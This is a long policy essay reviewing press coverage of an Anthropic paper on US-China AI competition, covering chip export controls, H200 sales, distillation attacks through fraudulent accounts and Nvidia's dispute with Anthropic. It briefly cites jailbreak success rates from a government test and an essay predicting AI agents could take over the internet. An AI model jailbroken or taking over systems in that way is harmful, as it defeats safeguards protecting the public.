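Anthropic's answer to Robinson's charge depends on which of the company's complaints the charge is aimed at. In the paper, Anthropic complains that the Chinese laboratories "free-ride on decades of foundational research", billions of dollars of investment and the work of thousands of engineers. A novelist whose books were used to train Claude could say almost the same about Anthropic. Robinson's charge succeeds against this complaint, and Anthropic doesn't answer it in the paper.

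Anthropic also objects to the laboratories' use of fraudulent accounts. Taking text from a public web page involves no such fraud, so the two practices do differ. But Anthropic settled piracy claims with authors in 2025, which makes the difference smaller.

The charge of hypocrisy does not apply to Anthropic's complaint about safety. In its February post on distillation, Anthropic warned that a competitor who copies a model's abilities does not copy its safeguards, such as those that stop people using AI to develop bioweapons. Whether a copied model has safeguards does not depend on how Anthropic trained the original, so a reader can think the company hypocritical and still want the copying to stop.

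Robinson did not mention the fraudulent accounts. Among the eleven reports, only The Decoder and Siol explained that the laboratories created thousands of them. The rest either left distillation undefined or described only the ordinary technique. Punjab Kesari listed distillation among the ways of getting illicit compute, although Anthropic treats access to chips and access to models as separate problems with separate remedies. When a report omits the fake accounts, the alleged conduct is hard to distinguish from what every AI company does, so the charge of hypocrisy looks stronger than it is.

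Robinson asked a better question about chips. He asked how successful the export controls could have been, given that Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and yet many experts put China only several months behind. Anthropic's reply is that Chinese laboratories got round the controls, and that without them China would have had everything it needed to match or pass the US. Anthropic is therefore judging success by comparison with a world without controls. This is coherent, but neither side can observe that world, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how large the gap would have been in it.

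Robinson overstated his case elsewhere when he wrote that the paper implies China is incapable of innovating and can only ride on America's coattails. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with "world-class, innovative talent" and blames their lag on a shortage of chips. Robinson also cited reports of huge strides in Chinese chip design, and Beijing's attempts to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips, as evidence against the paper. But Chinese chipmakers could make huge strides from a low base and still be far behind, and he did not address the estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026.

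### Anthropic's interests, and Europe's

Four of the eleven reports suggested that Anthropic had something to gain. Robinson thought many readers would suspect that the distillation of its own models was the company's "chief motivation". Saporiti wrote that both the future of democracy and the revenue of AI companies were at stake, though the paper didn't mention the revenue. MEXC reported that some industry watchers found Anthropic's position irresponsible and self-interested, and Particle.news reported that some analysts found it self-serving.

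It is doubtful that those last two accounts should refer to "critics" in the plural. MEXC's article names only one, Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Particle.news names none. Graylin said that Anthropic's worries about misuse deserved attention, but that its "arms-race framing pushes us in the wrong direction at exactly the wrong moment". His quoted remarks are not about money. The reports give his serious objection about policy less space than the suspicion about motives.

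A law against distillation attacks would protect Claude from copying. Tighter chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic would bear little of the cost, since it sells neither chips nor access to Claude in China. Government help for exports of American AI would help it sell abroad. This interest is a good reason to check the company's figures against other sources, but none of the four reports did so. Saporiti came closest, on a side issue, by quoting Paolo Stagno, research director of the security company Crowdfense. Stagno played down the long list of Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview had found, because a hacker cannot exploit every bug.

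Anthropic cautions in the paper that calling the competition a "race" can suggest a finish line, when it expects an ongoing contest. Financial Express and Punjab Kesari still put the word in their headlines, and ThePrint and Sherwood News used it near the top of their articles. Their choice is understandable, because Anthropic itself writes a few paragraphs later that the contest is "in large part a race for compute", and describes a neck-and-neck race as the danger in the second scenario.

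Only two of the five European writers raised concerns about Europe's place in the paper. Robinson pointed out that many countries, especially in Europe, regard both American and Chinese supremacy in AI as a threat to democracy, and that European governments want to depend less on American technology. Saporiti observed that the word "Europe" never appears, and that the role of America's allies in either scenario is unknown. He is right about the word, but the role is easier to work out than he suggests. Anthropic names the Netherlands and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and wants tighter limits on selling and servicing such machines in China. Europe would therefore have to give up some of its business with China to support a lead that, in the paper's good scenario, belongs to laboratories "all" based in the US. Neither writer made this objection,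 which is stronger than the one about the missing word.

ThePrint raised a different doubt about dividing the world into democracies and authoritarian states. Anthropic had warned about the Chinese army's use of AI, and ThePrint replied that the Pentagon wanted to use AI too. On 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and announced that it was turning the US military into "an AI-first fighting force". Anthropic would answer that it matters whether voters can remove the government that commands the army. ThePrint did not consider that answer, and it made two mistakes. It wrote that the Chinese army could buy commercial AI systems, but the paper says it already does. It also wrote that Anthropic had ended its partnership with the US government, when Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

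### The summit and the chip sales

Eight of the eleven reports mentioned Trump's visit, most of them as background. Financial Express, Punjab Kesari and Newsbeast did not mention it. The Decoder inferred a motive from the visit, and Siol wrongly said the paper came out just before Trump and his delegation travelled to China.

Anthropic was asking for tighter chip controls just as news broke that Washington had cleared sales of the H200. Only Robinson, Siol and MEXC's article mentioned the H200. The other eight reports covered what Anthropic wanted from the US government without mentioning that the government was moving in the opposite direction. Robinson concluded that Anthropic could "draw little comfort" from an administration whose attitude to China kept changing. Siol named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the approved buyers and, citing Reuters, added that no chips had yet been delivered,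 apparently because Beijing had decided against it. Siol also dated the approvals to 14 May, the day the paper came out, but that was the day Reuters reported them.

MEXC's article covered the summit at greater length than any of the others, but its quotations do not support the conflict it described. Under a heading about critics and diplomats pushing back, it quotedGuo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who said on 15 May that China favoured developing AI in an open and inclusive way. That is a standard statement of Chinese policy, and the article does not indicate that Guo had read the paper or been asked about Anthropic. The article also reported that Trump confirmed the H200 "did come up" with Xi, but left out that he had denied it moments before.

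### Reuters, the Associated Press and the large American newspapers

Thirteen web searches for coverage of the paper found no report by Reuters, the Associated Press or a large American daily. This is only weak evidence that they ignored it, because none of the searches included the outlets' names. The searches could also have missed news agency stories that local sites ran under different headlines, or a paragraph about the paper in a long article about the summit.

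The news agencies were interested in the subject, even if they did pass over the paper. The Associated Press had covered the White House memorandum on distillation in April, and Reuters was reporting on the H200 on the day the paper came out. The press had also been quick to report Anthropic's February accusation. Semafor's short item *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) appeared the next morning and noted that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier.

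Coverage of a later essay suggests that the May paper lacked something new to report and a response from a government. On 12 September Amodei published a long essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and, as part of it, for keeping the chip restrictions on China. Two days later ABC News was running a wire story about it, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), which San Diego's public broadcaster also carried as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The advice on chips was much the same as in May, but this time the Chinese foreign ministry had answered a reporter's question about the essay, and Trump had attacked calls for a slowdown on the same day. The essay also predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. In May, the measures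 Anthropic wanted were "nothing new", as Robinson put it, no government had answered the company, and reporters in Beijing were covering the two presidents.

Searches also return a good deal of material that no journalist wrote. *Anthropic Urges Aggressive US Action to Maintain AI Lead Over China* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson telling reporters that China could narrow the gap "through illicit distillation of our frontier models". The quotation is not in the paper and is almost certainly invented. The text also refers to a Biden administration, 16 months after Biden left office. A second site, Casinoindex (2026), carried it under the same title within a day of the paper's release. Counting search results would give these two pages the same weight as The Register and Il Sole 24 Ore together.

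Articles found in this way are good evidence of what particular outlets printed, and often of who copied whom. They cannot show how many people read the news, what share of a country's press used the word AGI, or whether Greek newspapers in general expected China to win. The evidence is thinnest for Japan, where a single article on a portal is not enough to describe how the national press received the paper. To find out whether the agencies and the large dailies reported it, someone would have to search their archives for the week of 14 May.

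## The case for widening the US lead before negotiating with China

Most reporters repeated Anthropic's figures without checking them, although several of the figures have a public source. The argument behind the figures has five claims, and the last two, about safety and diplomacy, depend on the first three.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back | Good evidence |
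| They stay close through smuggled chips, remote access and distillation attacks | Good evidence that they use these routes, little on how much each contributes |
| Closing the routes would extend the US lead to between 12 and 24 months | Judgement |
| A long lead would ease the pressure to skip safety work | Judgement, with some evidence against it |
| A long lead would give Washington leverage in talks | Judgement |

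The argument is strongest when it starts from something Washington can control, the supply of American chips. Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on these chips, and they need ever more compute. As AI models do more of the research, the country with more chips will in effect have more researchers. Anthropic concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". On this reasoning, a lead secured in 2026 would tend to grow by itself.

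### How short of chips are Chinese laboratories?

Anthropic estimates Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the generous case for Huawei in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips, taken from its public roadmap, by the number he expected the company to make. In the generous case, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, and it makes 6.75 million and about 10 million in the same years. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and its output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027.

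McGuire's generous figure for Huawei's output in 2025 now looks realistic. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate, and Tom's Hardware later reported that the research firm IDC had counted around 812,000. However, McGuire had also assumed that all of the chips would be Huawei's best model. Nvidia maintains that China's AI systems are competitive, but according to The Wire China, Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's even by Nvidia's own numbers. McGuire's estimate for 2027 is less secure because it relies on the roadmap that Huawei published in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a newer and more ambitious roadmap from 2026.

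The larger problem is that these percentages compare what two companies make, and Chinese laboratories don't train only on Huawei's chips. IDC also counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to the Chinese market in 2025, more than half of the total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of that year China would have 4.6 million AI chips, about a third of the US's 14.3 million, though a smaller share of the processing power because the US has better chips. Chinese laboratories therefore have far more compute than 4% suggests, which largely explains how their models can be only months behind. They bought some of it legally, including Nvidia's H20 when Washington allowed its sale, but Anthropic leaves these purchases out when it explains why the gap is small.

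Anthropic's other main estimate is an elevenfold American advantage in compute under tighter rules. It attributes this to "one study" that it does not name in the text, and it gives no ratio for the present, so it is unclear how much of that advantage the new rules would add. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted only chips made in 2026. It estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times with no exports and no smuggling, and of 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited sales of the H200. Anthropic's figure is moderate by comparison, although the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

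The institute's range is good evidence that the compute gap depends heavily on what Washington decides, which is the part of the argument that matters most to Anthropic. IFP (2026) later calculated that the January 2026 H200 rule could allow up to a million chips into China. Together they would have about four times the computing power of the chips Chinese factories could make that year.

The controls on chipmaking equipment probably had an even larger effect. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received at least one extreme ultraviolet machine, which is used to print the most advanced chips, if the sale had gone ahead in 2019. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC could then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips.

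The shortage has causes besides export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, especially startups, were also short of money. He compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get the chips to fill their data centres. If Chan is right, some of the gap would remain without any controls, and tighter controls would widen it less than Anthropic expects.

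### Would closing the routes add a year to the lead?

Chinese companies almost certainly use the routes Anthropic wants to close. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

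Washington could act on part of this without a new law. The Commerce Department can already restrict what foreign data centres do with American chips by attaching conditions to export licences, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It has not historically used this power, probably because it did not see remote access as an imminent threat. It has far fewer tools for data centres inside the US, which Chinese companies probably also use, though much less is known about this. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to bring remote access under export rules, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper.

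Anthropic does not estimate how much each route contributes, so its figure of 12 to 24 months is a judgement about their combined effect. It adds that tighter chip controls would also hamper distillation, because a laboratory needs a minimum of compute to distil effectively. McGuire gave a very similar forecast the day before the paper came out. He put the lead at eight months and thought much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24, but he did not show a calculation either. His forecast is not fully independent support for Anthropic's, since their figures for Huawei match.

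A rough calculation suggests the forecast is at least plausible. According to McGuire, the compute needed for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with a third of its rival's compute could match a given training run about nine months later, and a country with an eleventh could match it about 20 months later. Nine months is close to McGuire's estimate of today's gap, and 20 months is within Anthropic's range.

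But this assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their largest training runs, and that only compute affects a model's quality. Better algorithms would shorten both delays, because a lab that is behind could match last year's American model with fewer chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a reason to expect less from tighter chip controls. It compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many, and each one costs more. Similarly, a chip shortage limits a country's whole AI industry more than it limits any single training run. Tighter controls might therefore do more to stop China from selling AI abroad than to weaken its best model. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran,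 which is consistent with this view.

If RAND is right, Anthropic would still have a case for the controls, because it counts adoption and exports among the fronts of the competition. But its case for a one-to-two-year lead in the models themselves would be weaker, and its claims about safety and talks with China require that lead.

### Would a long lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese models are close, companies in both countries hurry to release new ones without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Most of its evidence, however, concerns how carefully Chinese laboratories handle safety now, rather than the effects of a close race.

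The jailbreak figures, 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 8% for American models, come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST announced the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so Anthropic did not choose the worst result.

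The two percentages are good evidence that DeepSeek had not defended its model against one well-known trick, but they do not measure the models' overall safety. The model was also nearly a year old when Anthropic cited the test. Anthropic also cites a more recent independent assessment, from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

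Anthropic states that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025, but names no source in the text. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) cites a newer, higher count by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that studies AI safety, which found that five of ten leading developers had reported safety results with a release over the past year. The two samples differ, so the counts cannot show exactly how much changed. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but protection against losing control of AI systems was not.

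Chinese developers trail the most careful American ones on safety. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and DeepSeek failed. But American developers are not necessarily careful. Elon Musk's xAI also failed, scoring below Z.ai and Alibaba.

None of these results show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful, and what the companies did in 2026 suggests it would not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The companies did so while American models were ahead. Anthropic could reply that a lead of several months is too short to make anyone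 feel safe.

But Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that American laboratories feel the strongest pressure from one another. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, they would be competing for the same customers, however far behind China was.

The claim is more convincing for governments. A safety law would bind all American labs equally, so none would lose ground to another. The main competitive argument against passing it would be that the US could fall behind China. A long lead would weaken that argument, though Congress might still decline to act.

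Tighter controls could also make Chinese models less safe. At China's main AI conference, several Chinese participants argued that the chip restrictions left laboratories with fewer resources for testing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and the same account found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules. But a company that is short of chips has to choose between training and testing, and it would probably cut testing.

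### Would a long lead help in talks?

Anthropic expects a US lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but says little else about how the lead would produce agreement. McGuire explains more of the reasoning in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration held the first official US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. By his account, Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most serious shared dangers, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" as long as it thinks it can catch up. According to Tech Times, he said at a briefing on 15 May that catching up was Beijing's "number-one priority".

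He proposes a campaign of "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close every gap in the export controls. He reasons that if China were far behind and falling further back, it would see American AI as a threat and would welcome even modest limits on it. He also thinks China would keep its side of a bargain, because the US could use its better models to detect cheating and then retaliate.

McGuire's main historical example fits this theory badly. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that nine months later they signed two agreements, on a hotline and on nuclear tests. But the US had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the years when talks failed. By his account, a shared fright brought the two sides to agreement after a long American lead had not. McGuire considers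 waiting for a similar shock over AI and reasonably rejects it as a gamble on disaster, but the danger of waiting doesn't show that pressure would work.

If China's reason for signing is to limit American AI, the theory also requires the US to accept limits when its lead is greatest and it least needs a deal. McGuire does not explain why it would agree. Anthropic proposes no such limits in the paper and describes a growing American lead as the good outcome.

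Anthropic and McGuire agree on chips but differ on talks. Anthropic supports safety dialogue "with AI experts in China, when possible", and notes that more researchers there have begun to worry about the risks. It does not accuse Beijing of negotiating in bad faith or make a longer lead a condition for starting talks. McGuire would also accept official talks, mostly to build relationships, but he thinks an effective agreement is impossible for now. He would limit the talks to safety, whereas Anthropic hopes the US lead will also give Washington leverage on trade and other matters.

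Bessent was more optimistic than either. He thought the existing lead was long enough for useful talks about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, while McGuire thought it was too short for Beijing to accept any real constraint. Both could be right, because the US and China both want to stop terrorists, and an agreement on that would not require China to abandon its effort to catch up.

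The Geneva talks do not settle when to negotiate. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer (2026) described the talks in nearly the same way as McGuire and also rejected any deal that would trade chips for safety promises. Yet he concluded that the two governments should begin negotiating that week. He wrote that there would never be a good time, but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

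## The case for selling American chips to China

Anthropic and McGuire want the US to prolong China's shortage of chips, but Nvidia thinks the shortage mostly helps Huawei. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* reports that Jensen Huang made this case in May 2025, after Washington had stopped sales of the H20. He said China already had AI, so what mattered was whether its huge market would "run on American platforms". He argued that keeping American chips out would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition at home and make them stronger abroad.

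The argument is about software as well as chips. Developers write AI programs with a chip company's tools, and Nvidia's tools, CUDA, are built for its own hardware. A Chinese laboratory that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code, which is a good reason to stay with Nvidia. Once it has switched, going back would mean doing that work again, so it tends to stay with Huawei, whose tools improve as more customers use them. On this view, export controls force Chinese laboratories to switch, and Huawei later sells the improved product around the world.

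Huang still held this view in December 2026, when he wrote in remarks to Congress that the US could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". But he accepted that sales should have national security boundaries, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Administration officials made a more limited argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Officials had apparently concluded that such sales could slow China's push for self-sufficiency as long as Nvidia kept its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Trump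 reasoned similarly in November, when he suggested that Washington might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

Supporters' weakest argument is that sales to China would pay for American research. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, warned in May 2025 that losing a Chinese market worth nearly $50 billion would seriously harm the company, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Yet in the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, and licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were only about 2% of that revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). At that rate, the whole $50 billion would add only about a tenth to Nvidia's annual revenue.

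### From Trump's approval to a stockpile in Hong Kong

The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best AI chip China could legally buy. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale, Alibaba and ByteDance asked Nvidia about buying it, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said that developers of the leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia cards for training. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips by then.

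The Commerce Department published its new rule on 15 January. The department would now review each application for such exports instead of presuming that it would refuse. The number of chips exported to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Independent testers in the US had to check the chips first, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

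Beijing was slower to agree. Its officials held emergency meetings in December, and one proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) reported that Beijing had given full approval. Huang said that orders had arrived and Nvidia was restarting production. But according to Semafor, Nvidia had still not sold any H200s in China when Trump flew to Beijing two months later.

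Huang's late addition to the delegation therefore raised hopes of a deal. On 14 May Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten buyers. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips (The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*), or roughly 750,000 in all. The buyers included the large internet companies, the retailer JD.com, and the electronics makers Lenovo and Foxconn (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Bessent would not confirm a deal, and Trump went home without one. Washington had already given its permission, so Trump and Huang had little more to offer on the H200, and Beijing had told its companies to wait.

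China relented slightly in July, when officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models. The total might be under 200,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 in August.

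Accounts differ on where the two companies could use the chips. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* said they could be used only in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported only that most of the chips the United States allowed each company, by then up to 100,000, had to stay off the mainland. In November CNA carried a Reuters report that some H200s had entered China and that several internet companies held about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission.

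Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. American intelligence officials believe Alice Huang was in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, and Beijing denies spying. On 17 November Kress, who was then running Nvidia, announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

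By then the administration was openly divided. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was delaying restrictions on exports of some Nvidia chips to China, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The day before Kress's announcement, the department had issued a rule against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres.

### Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic

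The two companies are also partners. Nvidia is investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to take up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from it (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's Huang Says Mythos Shows Need for US-China AI Dialogue*). In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang praised Anthropic and blamed himself for not investing earlier, when Google and Amazon won the company over to their own chips (thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*).

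Anthropic and Nvidia began arguing publicly over China in 2025. Anthropic called for tighter export controls and described smugglers who hid chips in prosthetic baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. It also asked for more enforcement money and lower limits on exports to a middle tier of countries, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*. Fortune reported that an Nvidia spokesperson responded by telling American companies to innovate rather than "tell tall tales." Nvidia mocked the two strangest anecdotes, but Anthropic's claim that smuggling was a serious problem did not depend on either.

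Anthropic was right about that claim. Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, although Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a list of barred customers that June. Senators confronted Huang with the interview on 3 December 2026. He said his statements had been truthful and he did not recall when he learned of the ban (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). But he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. A separate study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models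 that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called chip sales to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Huang told Patel that the comparison was "lunacy", according to NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea'*. The analogy is poor because a warhead is useful only as a weapon, while most buyers of AI chips want them for ordinary business. But it conveys Amodei's view that no commercial gain could justify the risk.

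Patel asked what would happen if China used American chips to train a model as capable as Mythos. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which was "abundantly available in China". He said the country had plenty of energy and empty data centres, and could make up for weaker chips by combining more of them.

Huang may be right that China could find enough chips for one such model, but its companies seem much less likely to have enough overall. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier and a sign that the chips were scarce. When Washington restricted the use of foreign data centres in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

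Nvidia does not appear to have replied to Anthropic's May paper, but Huang later questioned Amodei in person at the White House about his AI warnings, according to Stan (2026), *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Anthropic's paper anticipated Nvidia's main objection. It noted that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its state chip fund years before the export controls. This shows that Beijing already wanted its own chip industry, but the controls may still have helped that industry grow. The state can fund factories, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei while they could get better chips from Nvidia.

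Chinese companies did step up their work on AI chips after the first controls in October 2022, and Huawei has made significant progress since. Some of that would have happened without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the resulting boom raised demand for AI chips everywhere.

Anthropic has a better argument about supply. Chinese factories lack the machines to make the most advanced chips and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale, so demand alone cannot get more of them made. Extra demand still brings in money and engineers, but without better machines it may raise prices more than output. Even while the administration was selling the H200, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June that the controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial. The better those controls work, the less a ban on selling chips to China can speed up Huawei.

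Reports of Chinese progress should be read with care for the same reason. The AI company Zhipu has opened a one-gigawatt data centre that uses no Nvidia chips, and James said Chinese chips had cornered the home market. But Huawei can gain market share without making more chips, because Nvidia is absent. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

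Beijing's handling of the H200 is probably the best evidence for Huang's view that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, because Chinese officials evidently agreed with him. They kept out chips that their own companies badly wanted, partly because they feared depending on the US and partly to steer business to domestic chipmakers.

But the same evidence counts against Huang's remedy of selling American chips to China. He had warned Washington against shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition, and in 2026 Beijing shielded them itself. In July it reportedly let companies use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered them to Chinese chips for inference, where those are good enough. China could so gain computing power while Huawei lost few sales. Under the proposal to tie imports to domestic purchases, companies importing H200s would also have had to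 buy Chinese chips.

A defender of Nvidia could answer that American export controls caused this caution. After years of bans on one Nvidia chip after another, any sensible Chinese official would plan for the next one. That is a fair criticism of the controls, but the same caution makes it less likely that lifting them would restore China's old dependence on American chips. Permission to sell the H200 had not restored it after a year.

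Anthropic also quoted an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, sales would strengthen Chinese AI without weakening Huawei, the opposite of what officials in Washington hoped. But the executive had a reason to say this, because a cloud company wants to buy the chips.

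The controls would backfire if they spurred Chinese factories to more than replace the chips they block. The Institute for Progress estimates that a million H200s would amount to about four times China's own 2026 output, so Chinese production would have had to grow fivefold to make up for their loss within the year. Nothing suggests that the controls would increase production that much.

A much smaller boost to Chinese production could matter more over ten years. Huang is concerned with which country's chips the world's data centres will use in the long run, while Anthropic is mainly concerned with the years before transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, faster progress by Huawei in the 2030s is worth accepting in exchange for a chip shortage in China now. If it takes much longer, Huang's argument becomes much stronger.

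## Objections from Chinese state media and from a scholar of China

Nvidia objected to Anthropic's policy on chips. Writers in Chinese state media mostly objected to Anthropic's motives, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objected to its reasoning. A suspect motive is a reason to check an argument but doesn't refute it, because a company can profit from correct advice.

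### Science and Technology Daily on Anthropic's motives

The state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded within a week. On 20 May, its English website published *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), which devoted three sentences to Anthropic's paper. Tang and Hu wrote that Anthropic was protecting its commercial interests and that true technology companies despise the suppression of foreign peers. Ten days later, Hu Dingkun and another colleague, Liang Yilian, published the longer article in the newspaper that called the release "inexplicably ill-timed".

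Liang and Hu complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. This is only half fair, because they leave out Anthropic's support in the paper for safety talks with Chinese experts. But Anthropic also thinks such talks go best when the US is far ahead, so to Beijing the offer looks like an invitation to talk after China has fallen further behind. The release did no visible harm to the summit, since five days later Beijing confirmed that the two governments would start talks on AI. Congress was debating chip controls that month, which could explain the timing.

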